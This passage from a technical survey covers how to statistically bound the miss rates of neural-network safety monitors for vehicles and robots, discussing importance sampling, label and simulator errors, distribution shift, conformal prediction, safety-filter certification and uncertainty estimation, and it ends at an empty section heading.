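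Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, try to build that confidence from the way developers collect data, choose a network's structure, train it and verify it, but they leave several steps as open problems. A good record with earlier networks adds only a little. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula for development methods, ten successes out of ten, with no other knowledge, imply a probability of 11/12, close to 90%, that the next product also succeeds. But few developers have shown that ten earlier networks each missed at most 1 in 100,000 hazards.

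### Simulating rare hazards and reweighting the results

Butler and Finelli found that even extreme requirements can be tested for one kind of system, which receives inputs rarely in use but can process each one quickly in a test. Flight control software doesn't fit this description because it handles ten or more inputs a second, but a monitor partly does, because only hazardous situations count towards its miss rate. If a simulator can create these situations on demand and run each in ten seconds, 30,000 of them take 83 hours on one computer, whereas encountering that many in operation would take 300,000 hours. Operational records are still needed to estimate how often such situations arise in use, which is $\lambda_H$ in the previous section.

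Testers can go further and simulate difficult conditions more often than they occur, then correct for this by giving each result a weight. The technique is known as importance sampling. If situation $x$ has probability $u(x)$ in use and $s(x)$ in the simulation, the estimated miss rate is

$$\hat m=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{u(x_i)}{s(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{the monitor misses } x_i\},$$

where the last factor is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise.

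Suppose that 1% of hazardous situations in use occur in fog. Testers simulate 10,000 situations in fog and 10,000 in clear air, and the monitor misses 50 of the foggy ones and 1 of the clear ones. The raw miss rate of 51 in 20,000 is far higher than the rate to expect in use, because half the tests were in fog. To correct for this, each foggy result gets a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, and each clear one a weight of 0.99/0.5, or 1.98. The weighted misses total 2.98 in 20,000, or about 1.5 per 10,000. If the testers had drawn all 20,000 situations at the frequencies met in use, only about 200 would have been foggy, with about one expected miss among them, too few to measure the effect of fog.

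The single miss in clear air contributes two thirds of the estimate, which makes the result fragile. Even if the test had found no misses in 10,000 clear-air situations, a miss rate of 3 per 10,000 in those conditions would still be plausible, which is more than the requirement allows. Oversampling helps only to the extent that misses are concentrated in conditions the testers know to oversample. A failure nobody anticipated may appear in the simulation only rarely and with a large weight, or not at all. The weights can also be wrong. If fog accounted for 3% of hazardous situations instead of 1%, the estimate would rise to 2.5 per 10,000.

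### Errors in the simulator, the labels and the logs

Fast simulation can provide enough trials, but their results may still be unreliable. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011, when computers had become fast enough to simulate very long tests, that confidence then depends on whether the test equipment and the oracle are trustworthy. Suppose that in 1 of every 1,000 hazardous situations the monitor succeeds in the simulator but would miss in reality, perhaps because the simulated camera is never dirty. The true miss rate is then at least 1 in 1,000, and even a billion simulated trials without a miss would not reveal it. To support the claim of 1 in 10,000, the testers would need evidence that such discrepancies are rarer than 1 in 10,000. Getting that evidence would require the large number of real hazardous situations that simulation was meant to replace.

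Data from real operation have a corresponding problem with labels. In the previous section's example, a million decisions include 100 hazardous ones, of which the monitor misses one. If the people who label them are wrong about 1 decision in 1,000, they mark about 1,000 safe decisions as hazardous. The monitor correctly raises no alarm for 990 of these, so its apparent miss rate is 90% instead of 1%. Rechecking every apparent miss would correct this. Hazards that both the labeller and the monitor miss are harder to find, because the two agree and nobody has a reason to check again. Such shared misses are most likely when they have the same cause, such as a pedestrian who is barely visible in the recording. Some cases have no single correct label. Zhao, Banks and colleagues note that when people disagree about the same image, no classifier can get below a certain error rate.

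When a monitor intervenes, it removes some of the evidence about whether it was right. If a car brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have prevented a collision or may have been unnecessary. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe how assessors use data recorded before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it, including how other road users might have reacted. They stress that the resulting label depends on the model used for the reconstruction. Assessors can avoid the problem by running the monitor without letting it intervene while a human drives, although the driver's reactions will then hide some hazards.

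The amount of detail in a test log can affect the conclusion. Salako and Muhammad consider an assessor who was 90% confident in a monitor before testing and reached the required 95% after a long run without errors. The monitor then makes one error. If the log records only that an error occurred, a long enough further run without errors restores the required confidence. If the log also records whether the error was a miss or a false alarm, the assessor's worst-case confidence can drop to zero and stay there however long the monitor then runs without error. This can happen because the assessor has no evidence about how a good monitor's errors divide between the two types. Good monitors might make only false alarms, in which case one miss would prove that this monitor is bad. The less detailed log therefore leads to the more optimistic conclusion, even though the assessor used it cautiously.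 Confidence can recover if the assessor has grounds for believing that even a good monitor makes some errors of each type.

### The estimate holds for the distribution sampled

Zhao, Banks and colleagues define a network's error rate as a sum over all possible inputs, in which each wrongly classified input counts in proportion to its probability in use:

$$G=\sum_{x}\mathbf{1}\{f_N(x)\neq f(x)\}\,O(x).$$

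Here $f_N(x)$ is the network's output, $f(x)$ is the correct output and $O(x)$ is the probability of meeting input $x$. The network's error rate $G$ therefore changes if the input distribution $O$ changes, even if the network stays the same. The zero-failure bound, conservative Bayesian inference and the basic form of conformal prediction, which the next section explains, all depend on testing with the right $O$.

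Developers often set aside a random part of the data they collected for training and test on that. Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues argue in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) that this generally does not give a realistic estimate of accuracy in use, because the test data share the peculiarities of the training data. They cite networks for detecting polyps (small growths in the bowel) that found significantly fewer when the hospital or the lighting changed. Collecting and labelling separate data from new conditions gives a better estimate, but it is often too expensive, and the data are unlikely to include every unusual case.

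The drop can be very large. *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues, 2025) reports an image classifier that scored 94% on test images from its training setting and between 24% and 27% on images from five other settings, such as grass or water. A classifier for pictures from automatic wildlife cameras dropped from 91% to 31% on shifted images. Reweighting can correct for a known condition that becomes more common, like the fog in the simulation, but not for a condition the test never included.

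### Measuring accuracy in use

The direct remedy is to keep labelling data after deployment. Salako and Muhammad cite an American field trial of collision warnings that recorded sensor data ten times a second, along with video. Analysts reviewed the recordings and sorted the results into valid alerts, false alerts, missed alerts and correct silences. For a safety monitor, each record should also include the software version and operating conditions, so assessors can calculate error rates separately for, say, city streets at night.

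Labelling all the alarms gives the monitor's precision directly. Misses are harder to find. In the example, the monitor raises no alarm on about 990,000 of a million decisions, and only one of these is a miss, so an analyst who labels 10,000 of them at random has a 1% chance of finding it. A more efficient method is to label many decisions that the predictor scored just below the alarm threshold, along with a smaller random sample of the rest, and to weight the results as in importance sampling. This can still leave undetected the misses that the predictor scored far below the threshold. Accidents, near-accidents and interventions by human drivers reveal some of these, but only after the monitor has failed.

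Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues estimate a network's accuracy during use without new labels. They first measure its accuracy on normal data and on data with a distribution shift. During use, they estimate how common shifted inputs are with a detector of unfamiliar inputs (examined in a later section). The estimated accuracy is the average of the two measured accuracies, weighted by how common each kind of input is.

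The detector makes errors too, so the method corrects its count. If it flags a fraction $\bar t$ of recent inputs, recognises shifted inputs with probability $a$ and normal inputs with probability $b$, the estimated share of shifted inputs is

$$\hat s=\frac{\bar t-(1-b)}{a+b-1}.$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.9 and the detector flags 26% of inputs, the estimated share of shifted inputs is $(0.26-0.1)/0.8$, or 20%. If the classifier is 94% accurate on normal images and 25% accurate on shifted ones, its estimated overall accuracy is $0.8\times94\%+0.2\times25\%$, or about 80%.

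Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues tested this on five sets of images: three of objects in varying settings, styles or camera types, one from wildlife cameras and one from bowel examinations. They mixed in shifted images at different rates and compared the estimates with the true accuracy. The estimates were typically off by one to ten percentage points. They were often at least ten times closer to the true accuracy than the figure usually quoted, the accuracy on normal data, when shifted images were common, but usually no closer when shifted images were rare.

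Small errors in the detector's measured reliability help explain this. If $b$ is measured as 0.90 but is really 0.89, and no inputs are shifted, the formula gives a shifted share of 1.25%, and the estimated accuracy in the example is almost one percentage point too low. The method also assumes that the shifted data measured beforehand resemble the shifted data encountered in use. The polyp network was 74% accurate on one unfamiliar set of images and 33% on another. If an operator had measured accuracy on the first set, but 20% of the inputs in use had been like the second, the estimate would have been about eight percentage points too high.

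Errors of this size are far too large for the safety claim in the example. The monitor is allowed to miss 0.01% of hazardous situations, and an error of one percentage point is a hundred times that. More images of the same kind would not reduce the error enough, since much of it comes from differences between shifts. However, the method can detect a fall from 94% to 80% in favourable cases. Such a fall would give an operator reason to restrict the system's use until new tests cover the changed conditions.

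## Bounding the error rate with conformal prediction

The tests in the previous section measure the error rate of a finished monitor. With conformal prediction, the engineer first chooses a tolerable error rate, then uses labelled examples to find the alarm threshold, or the margin of error around a prediction, that keeps to it. The method works with any predictor, including a network that nobody can interpret, and requires no knowledge of how the data are distributed. It does assume that the labelled examples are representative of use in a precise sense, and safety monitors easily violate this assumption. It also bounds an average error rate, which may not be the rate an assessor cares about.

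### From past errors to a margin of error

In *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) recommend split conformal prediction, which starts by dividing the labelled data into a training set and a calibration set. The calibration set is kept out of training because a network usually makes smaller errors on the examples it was trained on than on other data.

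Suppose a network predicts how close a car will come to any other vehicle in the next few seconds. The calibration set contains 99 situations in which the true distance is known, and the engineer wants a margin of error that is too small no more than 5% of the time.

1. Choose a nonconformity score, a number that is large when a prediction is bad. Here it is the difference between the predicted and the true distance.
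2. Compute the score for each of the 99 situations and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the score in position $p=\lceil (K+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$, where $K$ is the number of calibration examples, $\delta$ is the tolerated error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. Here $p$ is 95. Call this score $C$, and suppose it is 1.2 metres.
4. For each new situation, report every distance within $C$ of the prediction. If the network predicts 8 metres, this prediction set is the interval from 6.8 to 9.2 metres.

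The guarantee is that the score $R_0$ of a new situation satisfies

$$P(R_0\le C)\ge 1-\delta.$$

The probability that the interval contains the true distance, called the conformal coverage, is therefore at least 95%. If the scores have no ties, the coverage is also at most $1-\delta+1/(K+1)$, so the margin is not much wider than necessary.

The proof is a counting argument. Sorting the new score together with the 99 old ones gives 100 positions. If the new situation differs from the others only in having come last, its score is equally likely to land in any of them. The interval fails only if the score lands in one of the top five, which has a probability of 5%. The argument uses only the order of the scores, so it holds however accurate the network is, although a less accurate network has larger errors and needs a wider margin.

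All positions are equally likely if the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them has the same probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but calibration examples from one city and a new situation from another generally are not. The choice of population can be less obvious when a reachability checker labels the examples, because the engineer then decides which states to sample. *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2023) allows either a uniform sample of the possible states or one that follows the states the system visits. Both give a valid guarantee, but a bound calibrated on uniformly sampled states does not apply to the states a vehicle meets on the road.

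### Calibrating on hazardous situations only

A monitor could raise an alarm whenever the lower end of the interval falls below a safe distance. However, the tolerated error rate would apply to all decisions together, so conformal coverage, like accuracy, could be very high even if the network were wrong about every hazard.

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) remedies this for warning systems by calibrating only on hazardous situations. A predictor gives each situation a safety score, such as the predicted distance to the nearest car, and the monitor raises an alarm unless the score exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the engineer takes $K$ situations that were hazardous and uses the $p$-th lowest of their scores. The monitor then misses a new hazardous situation only if its score is higher than those of at least $p$ of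 the $K$ earlier ones. By the same counting argument, this happens with probability at most $\delta$, which now bounds the miss rate.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on recorded drives in Boston and Singapore, using an existing network to predict how other road users would move. With only 50 to 70 unsafe examples for calibration, the average miss rate over 100 random splits of the data stayed within the theoretical bound, and the false alarm rate was well below 1%. In a second test, the system had to warn when a robot gripper would fail to pick up an object. Raising the target miss rate from 5% to 10% raised the actual miss rate from 5% to 10% and cut the false alarm rate from 11% to 4%.

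They then replaced the gripper network's output with random numbers. The miss rate still met the target, but the system raised an alarm in 90% to 95% of the safe cases. A valid bound on misses therefore does not show that the predictor is good, and an assessor should accept one only if the false alarm rate is reported with it.

Because the threshold depends only on hazardous examples, hazards can be more common in the calibration data than in use. Engineers can produce them on demand in a simulator, as long as the mix of hazards matches the mix in use. The examples also have to be separate situations. Luo and colleagues drew one trajectory from each recorded scene, because trajectories from the same scene resemble each other. In the earlier example, each of the monitor's hazardous situations spans 36 decisions. A sensible score for a whole situation is the lowest safety score that the predictor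 gives before it is too late for the fallback. The bound then covers late alarms as well as missed ones.

Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, build the warning time into the calibration in a similar way. Their monitor should tell a test pilot to abort a manoeuvre at least 0.25 seconds before the sideways acceleration reaches half the acceleration of gravity. The aircraft's exact response to the controls is unknown, so they simulated the manoeuvre with randomly varied parameters until they had 50 unsafe runs, and recorded what the monitor would have observed 0.25 seconds before each violation. Their predictor, which is much simpler than a deep network, uses a linear formula to extrapolate from the last three readings. The score compares the predicted state's distance to the nearest unsafe example with its distance to the nearest safe one.

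Feldman and colleagues repeated the calibration with 10 sets of 50 unsafe runs and tested on 500 trajectories. The monitor's miss rate stayed below the target across the range of targets they tried. It raised fewer false alarms than versions without the forecasting step, but more than a simple limit on the predicted acceleration. The simple limit works because the safety requirement here is a single known number, whereas the nearest-example score could also handle requirements that only an expert can judge after the flight. With 50 unsafe examples, the strictest target the method can support is 1 in 51, or about 2%. The monitor forecasts only a quarter of a second ahead, roughly the time a person needs to react, so a real monitor would probably have to look further ahead.

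### How many hazardous examples the bound needs

Position $p$ must not exceed $K$, since there is no score beyond the last one. This requires

$$K\ge\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}.$$

A target of 1 in 10,000 therefore needs at least 9,999 hazardous examples (10,000 under the exact rule of Luo and colleagues, which includes a small correction). The monitor in the earlier example would need about 100,000 hours of operation to encounter that many. With fewer, a rule that uses only the order of the scores can meet the target only by raising alarms almost indiscriminately. Luo and colleagues prove that, with $K$ hazardous examples and a target of $\delta$, such a rule has a false alarm rate of at least $1-(K+1)\delta$, which is 90% for 999 examples at this target.

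With exactly 9,999 examples, the threshold is the highest safety score among them, so a single hazard determines how often the monitor raises false alarms. Conformal prediction finds a suitable threshold but cannot make the network better at separating hazards from safe situations. In the earlier example, a threshold that limited misses to 1 in 10,000 set off an alarm on more than one in six safe decisions, and a conformal threshold would on average cause about as many false alarms.

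The figure of 9,999 looks like a large saving over the 30,000 situations without a miss that a conventional test requires. The saving comes from a weaker guarantee. The probability in the conformal guarantee covers the random choice of the calibration set as well as the new situation, so the target is an average over all the monitors that different calibration sets would have produced. An operator installs only one of them. Lindemann and colleagues give the distribution from which the true miss rate of that one monitor follows. If the scores have no ties, it is a beta distribution,

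$$\text{miss rate}\sim\mathrm{Beta}(l,\;K+1-l),\qquad l=\lfloor (K+1)\delta\rfloor,$$

where $l$ is the number of positions, out of $K+1$, in which a new hazard would escape the alarm. The table shows what this implies.

| Hazardous examples | Target miss rate | Range containing 90% of monitors | Share of monitors above the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1% | 0.05% to 3.0% | 37% |
| 999 | 1% | 0.5% to 1.6% | 46% |
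| 9,999 | 1% | 0.84% to 1.17% | 49% |
| 9,999 | 0.01% | 0.0005% to 0.03% | 37% |

More calibration examples narrow the range of miss rates, but a large share of monitors stay above the target because the target applies to the average across monitors. The method is attractive because it can use small calibration sets, but with these the miss rate varies considerably. In a driving test with about 50 unsafe examples and a 6% target, Luo and colleagues report a variance of 0.0014 in the miss rate and describe it as very low. This corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, so a miss rate of nearly 10% would not have been unusual, although some of the variation comes from the small test sets.

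An assessor who wants confidence in one particular monitor can demand a stricter threshold. With 999 examples, a threshold set for 0.5% gives about 97% confidence that the true miss rate is below 1%. For 95% confidence in a miss rate below 1 in 10,000, the threshold must be the highest score among about 30,000 hazardous examples, the same number as in the conventional test. But the engineer can use these examples both to set the threshold and to support the claim, whereas the conventional test needs a threshold fixed in advance.

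Luo and colleagues put the advantage over conventional methods much higher. They compare their approach with Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on averages, under which the number of examples needed grows with the square of $1/\delta$. A target of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence would require 150 million examples. But Hoeffding's inequality is very loose when errors are rare, and an exact calculation for a monitor with no misses gives 30,000. The fair comparison is therefore between 9,999 examples for a guarantee that holds on average and 30,000 for one that holds with 95% confidence.

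### Requirements on whole trajectories

Many safety requirements cover a period of time, for example that an aircraft stays above 750 metres for the next two seconds. Engineers can write such requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually" that apply over stated time intervals. A trajectory's robustness value is the margin by which it satisfies or violates a requirement, positive if it satisfies the requirement and negative if it violates it. In the aircraft example, the robustness is the lowest altitude during the two seconds minus 750.

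*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin et al., 2023) describes two ways to bound the error of a network that predicts the trajectory. The direct method gives each calibration run one score, the predicted robustness minus the true robustness. A large score means the prediction was too optimistic. The monitor accepts a new run as safe only if its predicted robustness exceeds the calibrated margin $C$. The indirect method puts a margin around the predicted state at every future step and computes the worst robustness of any trajectory within these margins. All the margins must hold at once, so each of the $H$ steps is allowed an error rate of only $\delta/H$, where $\delta$ is the overall error rate. With 200 steps and an overall rate of 5%, each step is allowed 0.025%, which requires at least 3,999 calibration runs, while the direct method needs only 19. However,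 the indirect method also shows which part of a requirement is at risk and when.

In the first experiment, a simulated F-16 performed a manoeuvre to avoid hitting the ground. A recurrent network, which is designed for sequences, learned to predict the altitude from 1,520 runs, and another 5,680 runs were used for calibration. The direct method's margin held in 96 of 100 test runs, close to the intended 95%. No run that either method accepted as safe went below 750 metres, but the indirect method was more conservative.

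The second experiment used two neural controllers that steered a simulated car through a long bend. The 200 calibration runs were too few for the indirect method. With the direct method, the margin held in 95 of 100 test runs for each controller, and the monitor wrongly accepted one run as safe. The experiment also used the same networks for a more complicated requirement, that any large deviation from the lane centre must be followed within five seconds by five seconds of accurate driving. Engineers who change a requirement only have to recalculate the margin, a practical advantage over predictors trained for one requirement.

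The 5% in these experiments limits the share of all runs that are both unsafe and accepted. If only 5% of runs are unsafe, the monitor could accept every one of them without breaking the guarantee, so bounding the miss rate again requires calibration on hazardous runs. The experiments also fix the moment of prediction, such as step 230 of each F-16 run. A monitor that makes a new prediction at every step has many more chances to be wrong during a run. To account for this, *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses the largest scaled error in the whole run as the score, taken over all moments of prediction, all steps ahead and all surrounding agents. A single margin then covers the entire run without division by $H$.

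### An average can hide a dangerous subgroup

Suppose that 1% of hazardous situations occur in fog. A monitor that misses all of these and no others meets a 1% target for the miss rate, but it gives no protection to anyone driving in fog.

If the engineer knows about the fog, they can solve the problem by calibrating separately for foggy situations, just as calibrating on hazards separates them from safe situations. But to bound the miss rate in fog at 1 in 10,000, the engineer needs 9,999 hazardous situations in fog, which the example system would take about 10 million hours to encounter. The monitor must also be able to detect fog, and someone must have thought of fog beforehand.

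Lindemann and colleagues note in their survey that a guarantee for every individual input, though ideal, is impossible without further assumptions, such as a finite number of possible inputs. A calibration set will hardly ever contain the exact camera image that the monitor is processing, and we can infer the error on this image from errors on others only if we assume that similar images lead to similar errors. A method that had to be right for every conceivable relation between images and outcomes would need margins too wide to be useful.

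Margins can still vary with the input. One approach uses a second network to estimate how large each error is likely to be. It divides each calibration error by its estimate, computes a margin from these scaled errors, and multiplies that margin by the estimate for the new input. If the second network predicts larger errors in fog, the margin widens there. But the guarantee still holds only on average across inputs, so the error rate in fog can exceed the bound if the second network underestimates those errors.

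The flight-testing monitor shows how much the choice of average can matter. Feldman and colleagues treat the real aircraft as one more random draw from the simulated parameters, which fully determine how the manoeuvre unfolds. A 5% miss rate therefore means the monitor fails for 5% of the possible aircraft that become unsafe. If the actual aircraft is one of them, the monitor will miss the danger every time the manoeuvre is repeated. The guarantee does not bound the miss rate for this particular aircraft, which is the rate a test pilot would care about.

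Misses can also cluster in time. Luo and colleagues point out that an individual driver will rarely face more than one collision, so a bound on the probability of missing each one may be enough. A company with thousands of cars faces a further risk, because the guarantee allows many of them to miss hazards at around the same time.

### When conditions change after calibration

A distribution shift breaks exchangeability, so the guarantee no longer holds. The three main ways to address this each replace exchangeability with a different assumption.

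Robust conformal prediction assumes that the shift is no larger than a stated size, and makes the threshold stricter to allow for it. The calculation is simple when size is measured by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the total variation between the scores of hazards in calibration and in use is at most $r$, the miss rate can rise by at most $r$, so the engineer calibrates for $\delta-r$ instead of $\delta$. For a target of 1 in 10,000, this works only if $r$ is below 1 in 10,000. A simulator that is wrong about 1 hazardous situation in 1,000, like the one in the previous section, could exceed that limit tenfold. Allowing for a shift of even half that limit doubles the minimum number of examples to 19,999. The engineer also has to justify the value of $r$, and cannot do so with data from the calibration conditions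 alone.

Rahaman and colleagues try to keep the remaining shift small. They assume that conditions change mainly with an observable quantity such as traffic density. A generative network learns how trajectories depend on this quantity and produces artificial calibration data for the currently observed value. A robust margin covers the difference between the artificial and real data. In their simulations, a planner calibrated once on the original conditions had more safety violations than theirs. Their guarantee still assumes a limit on the generative network's error.

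Weighted conformal prediction assumes that only the frequencies of inputs change, while the relation between input and outcome stays the same. It weights calibration examples the same way importance sampling weights test results, and it has the same weaknesses when the engineer does not know the new frequencies or the calibration set has no examples of a condition.

Adaptive conformal prediction assumes almost nothing about the data and corrects itself during use. After each prediction it adjusts the error rate $\delta_t$ that it uses to set the margin:

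$$\delta_{t+1}=\delta_t+\gamma(\delta-e_t),$$

where $e_t$ is 1 if the last prediction was outside its margin and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ controls the size of the steps. An error makes the next margin wider, and each success makes it slightly narrower. The adjustments balance only if errors occur at the rate $\delta$, so the long-run error rate approaches the target whatever happens to the data.

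This guarantee is weak for rare and serious harm. It covers only the average over a long period, so a method could reach its target by being far too cautious most of the time and then failing badly. The system also has to learn the true outcome after every prediction, which is often impossible when the monitor has intervened. And if the bound applies to misses, the monitor can detect a shift only by missing hazards. At a target of 1 in 10,000, a single miss tightens the threshold so much that it takes 9,999 detected hazards to undo the change.

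In *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026) address another weakness, which is that the standard rule treats a near miss and a catastrophe the same way. They replace $e_t$ with $e_t(1+\beta c_t)$, where $c_t$ is the severity of any safety violation, from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is the weight given to severity. They prove that the long-run frequency of violations is then at most $\delta$ and the average severity per step at most $\delta/\beta$.

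Their tests ran for 10,000 steps on four simulated control problems in which the controller could perform better by leaving the safe region. The table gives their results for one of these problems, in which a car with a weak engine has to climb out of a valley.

| Target rate | Violations, standard rule | Violations, severity rule | Average severity, standard rule | Average severity, severity rule |
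|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.98% | 1.53% | 0.00376 | 0.00079 |
| 1% | 0.89% | 0.30% | 0.00023 | 0.00007 |

At the 10% target, the severity rule reduced task performance by about 7%. The proof assumes that prediction errors have a known limit and that an acceptable action exists at every step. Wu and colleagues suggest using an emergency manoeuvre such as braking as this action, so the guarantee relies on a trustworthy fallback. Even the lower violation rate of 0.30% is about 30 violations in 10,000 steps. That may be tolerable if a violation means that a robot drifts slightly out of its lane, but not if it means a collision.

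### When the monitor itself causes the shift

A monitor that intervenes changes which states the system visits, so the data used to set its threshold can stop being representative. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, encountered this problem with safety filters, which replace a controller's command when it would lead to an unsafe state. Their network estimates how much safety margin a learned fallback controller could preserve from a given state. They compared these estimates with simulated runs of the fallback from 10,000 states, calculated how far the network overestimates safety, and subtracted this amount from every later estimate. The filter switches to the fallback when the corrected estimate for the next state is zero or less.

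The test was a simulated overtaking manoeuvre with an oncoming vehicle. Without a filter, the car crashed or left the road in 46% of 50 runs. Five separately trained filters reduced this to between 2% and 22% when the calibrated estimates had an error rate of 6%. The worst filter had the largest correction. Tabbara and colleagues think the correction made its fallback take over much earlier, in states that were rare in its training and where it behaved unpredictably. Lower error rates did not reliably make the filters safer, although 50 runs are too few to rule out chance.

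Tabbara and colleagues also combined the five filters into an ensemble. The controller stays in charge as long as at least one filter approves the next state. Otherwise, the ensemble switches to the fallback with the highest corrected estimate. The version that reselected the fallback at every step failed in 4% of runs and the best single filter in 2%, a difference of one run. The ensemble avoided the poor performance of its worst filter, which is useful if nobody knows in advance which filter that is. However, the calibration of the individual filters does not carry over to the ensemble. If each filter's estimate is too optimistic 6% of the time and any one filter can approve a state, the chance of a wrong approval could be as high as 30%.

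The way around the problem is to certify whole trajectories with the monitor in the loop. The engineer fixes the controller, monitor, threshold and fallback, runs the complete system from $N$ randomly chosen starting states, and counts the $k$ runs that end in failure. Any shift that the monitor causes is then already present in the data. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, uses a conformal result for this purpose. With confidence of at least $1-\beta$, the true failure rate is no higher than $\epsilon$ if

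$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\epsilon^i(1-\epsilon)^{N-i}\le\beta.$$

If no run fails, $k=0$ and only the first term remains, so the condition becomes $(1-\epsilon)^N\le\beta$, which is the zero-failure bound from the previous section. Tabbara and colleagues express their certificate as a beta distribution for the probability of a safe run, $\mathrm{Beta}(N-k,\,k+1)$. This gives the same bound, so the conformal certificate is no stronger than one based on counting failures. For the ensemble's two failures in 50 runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 12%.

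Like the tests in the previous section, this certification assumes independent runs, representative starting states and an unchanged system. It includes failures of the fallback, which calibrating the predictor alone leaves out. But it bounds the failure rate per run, not per hazard. If a hazardous situation arises in 1 run in 100, 30,000 runs contain about 300 such situations, enough to support a bound of about 1% on the miss rate.

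A system that fails certification needs a stricter threshold, and the usual method applies it everywhere. Hu considers this wasteful for robots that work around people, because many failures occur only when the robot has misjudged what a person intends. In the simulated example, a car does not know whether the person crossing the road is on foot or riding a Segway, or which of nine points the person is heading for, and the person moves so that the car's estimates stay close to even. Standard certification would shrink the set of states in which the car may operate, removing states even where its estimates are reliable. Hu certifies the filter only where the estimates should be reliable, and obtains a considerably larger set of permitted states. The guarantee holds only in that region, so the car has to recognise during operation when its estimates become unreliable.

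## Deciding at run time when to distrust a prediction

Conformal prediction bounds an average error rate, but a monitor in use acts on one prediction at a time. If it could recognise predictions that are likely to be wrong, it could reject them, meaning it would decide at run time not to rely on them. Bortolussi and colleagues suggest that after a rejection the system can either switch to a safe fallback mode or pass the state to the slow reachability checker. Switching to the fallback after a needless rejection has the same effect as a false alarm, and the checker may take too long. The example monitor of the earlier sections looks 3.6 seconds ahead and its fallback needs two seconds, which leaves 1.6 seconds for checking. The checker averages 0.9 seconds per state for the cruise controller, which would fit, but 2.4 seconds for the water tanks, which would not.

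### Why an output score is not a probability

A network that classifies states as safe or hazardous first computes an unbounded number for each class, $z_0$ and $z_1$. Its last layer then converts these into scores with the softmax formula:

$$f_1(x)=\frac{e^{z_1}}{e^{z_0}+e^{z_1}},\qquad f_0(x)=1-f_1(x).$$

Predictions with a score of 0.99 need not be correct 99 times out of 100. The scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, as probabilities do, but the formula gives them this form for any $z_0$ and $z_1$. Training also tends to make the scores too extreme. Once a network classifies its training examples correctly, training can bring the outputs still closer to the labels 0 and 1 by enlarging all the $z$ values, which also makes the scores of wrong predictions on new states more extreme. Ferreira and colleagues therefore warn against using raw output scores to detect failures. Bortolussi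 and colleagues had tried this in earlier experiments, using the difference between the two scores to measure uncertainty. It detected errors poorly because the difference was often large for wrong predictions too.

A network's scores are calibrated if, for every score $s$, a fraction $s$ of the predictions with that score are correct. Engineers can check this on labelled examples kept out of training by grouping the predictions by score and counting how many in each group are correct. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides $z_0$ and $z_1$ by a constant before applying the softmax formula. Suppose predictions with a score of 0.99 are correct only 91% of the time. A score of 0.99 corresponds to a difference of 4.6 between the $z$ values, so dividing both by 2 reduces the difference to 2.3 and the score to 0.91.

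This correction does not change the order of the predictions, so a rule that rejects the 5% with the lowest scores rejects the same ones before and after it. Calibration gives the threshold a meaning, which helps an engineer choose it, but it does not make the network better at separating right predictions from wrong ones. Calibrated scores can even be useless. If 1 decision in 10,000 is hazardous, a predictor that gives every state a hazard score of 0.0001 is perfectly calibrated and never detects anything.

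### What ensembles and Bayesian networks add

An ensemble is a group of networks that engineers train separately, usually from different random starting weights. Their disagreement provides information that a single score lacks. Suppose that ten networks all give one state a score of 0.5, while for another state five give 0 and five give 1. The average is 0.5 both times. For the first state, the networks agree that the case is ambiguous. For the second, each network has learned a definite rule, but the training examples did not determine which rule is right. The usual names for these are aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals one bit for a fair coin, separates them:

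$$\underbrace{H(\text{average prediction})}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\text{average of } H(\text{each prediction})}_{\text{ambiguity}}+\underbrace{I}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

The total uncertainty is one bit for both states, but it is all ambiguity for the first and all disagreement for the second. When a monitor receives the exact state of the system, the ideal predictor $F^*$ gives a definite answer, so all the uncertainty should be disagreement. Ambiguity arises when the monitor receives only noisy or partial measurements, because a safe state and a hazardous one can then produce the same measurements.

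A Bayesian neural network replaces the group with a probability distribution over all possible weights. The engineer chooses a prior distribution, and Bayes' rule shifts probability towards weights that fit the training examples. The exact calculation is infeasible, so Bortolussi and colleagues compare two approximations. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo moves through the possible weights and collects sets of weights roughly in proportion to their probability. Variational inference fits a simpler distribution, such as a bell curve, to the exact one. With each method, they draw 100 samples for each state and record the mean and variance of the predictions.

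Disagreement is less useful for recognising inputs unlike the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that it shrinks as training examples accumulate. With unlimited data, the distribution over weights would narrow to a single set, and the disagreement would vanish for every input, even those unlike anything in the data. In the paper's experiment, a Bayesian last layer trained to distinguish aeroplanes, dogs and trucks became worse at detecting unfamiliar images as its training data grew, until it performed about as badly as an ordinary network. Developers with large datasets therefore gain the least from using these methods to detect unfamiliar inputs.

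### Neural predictive monitoring

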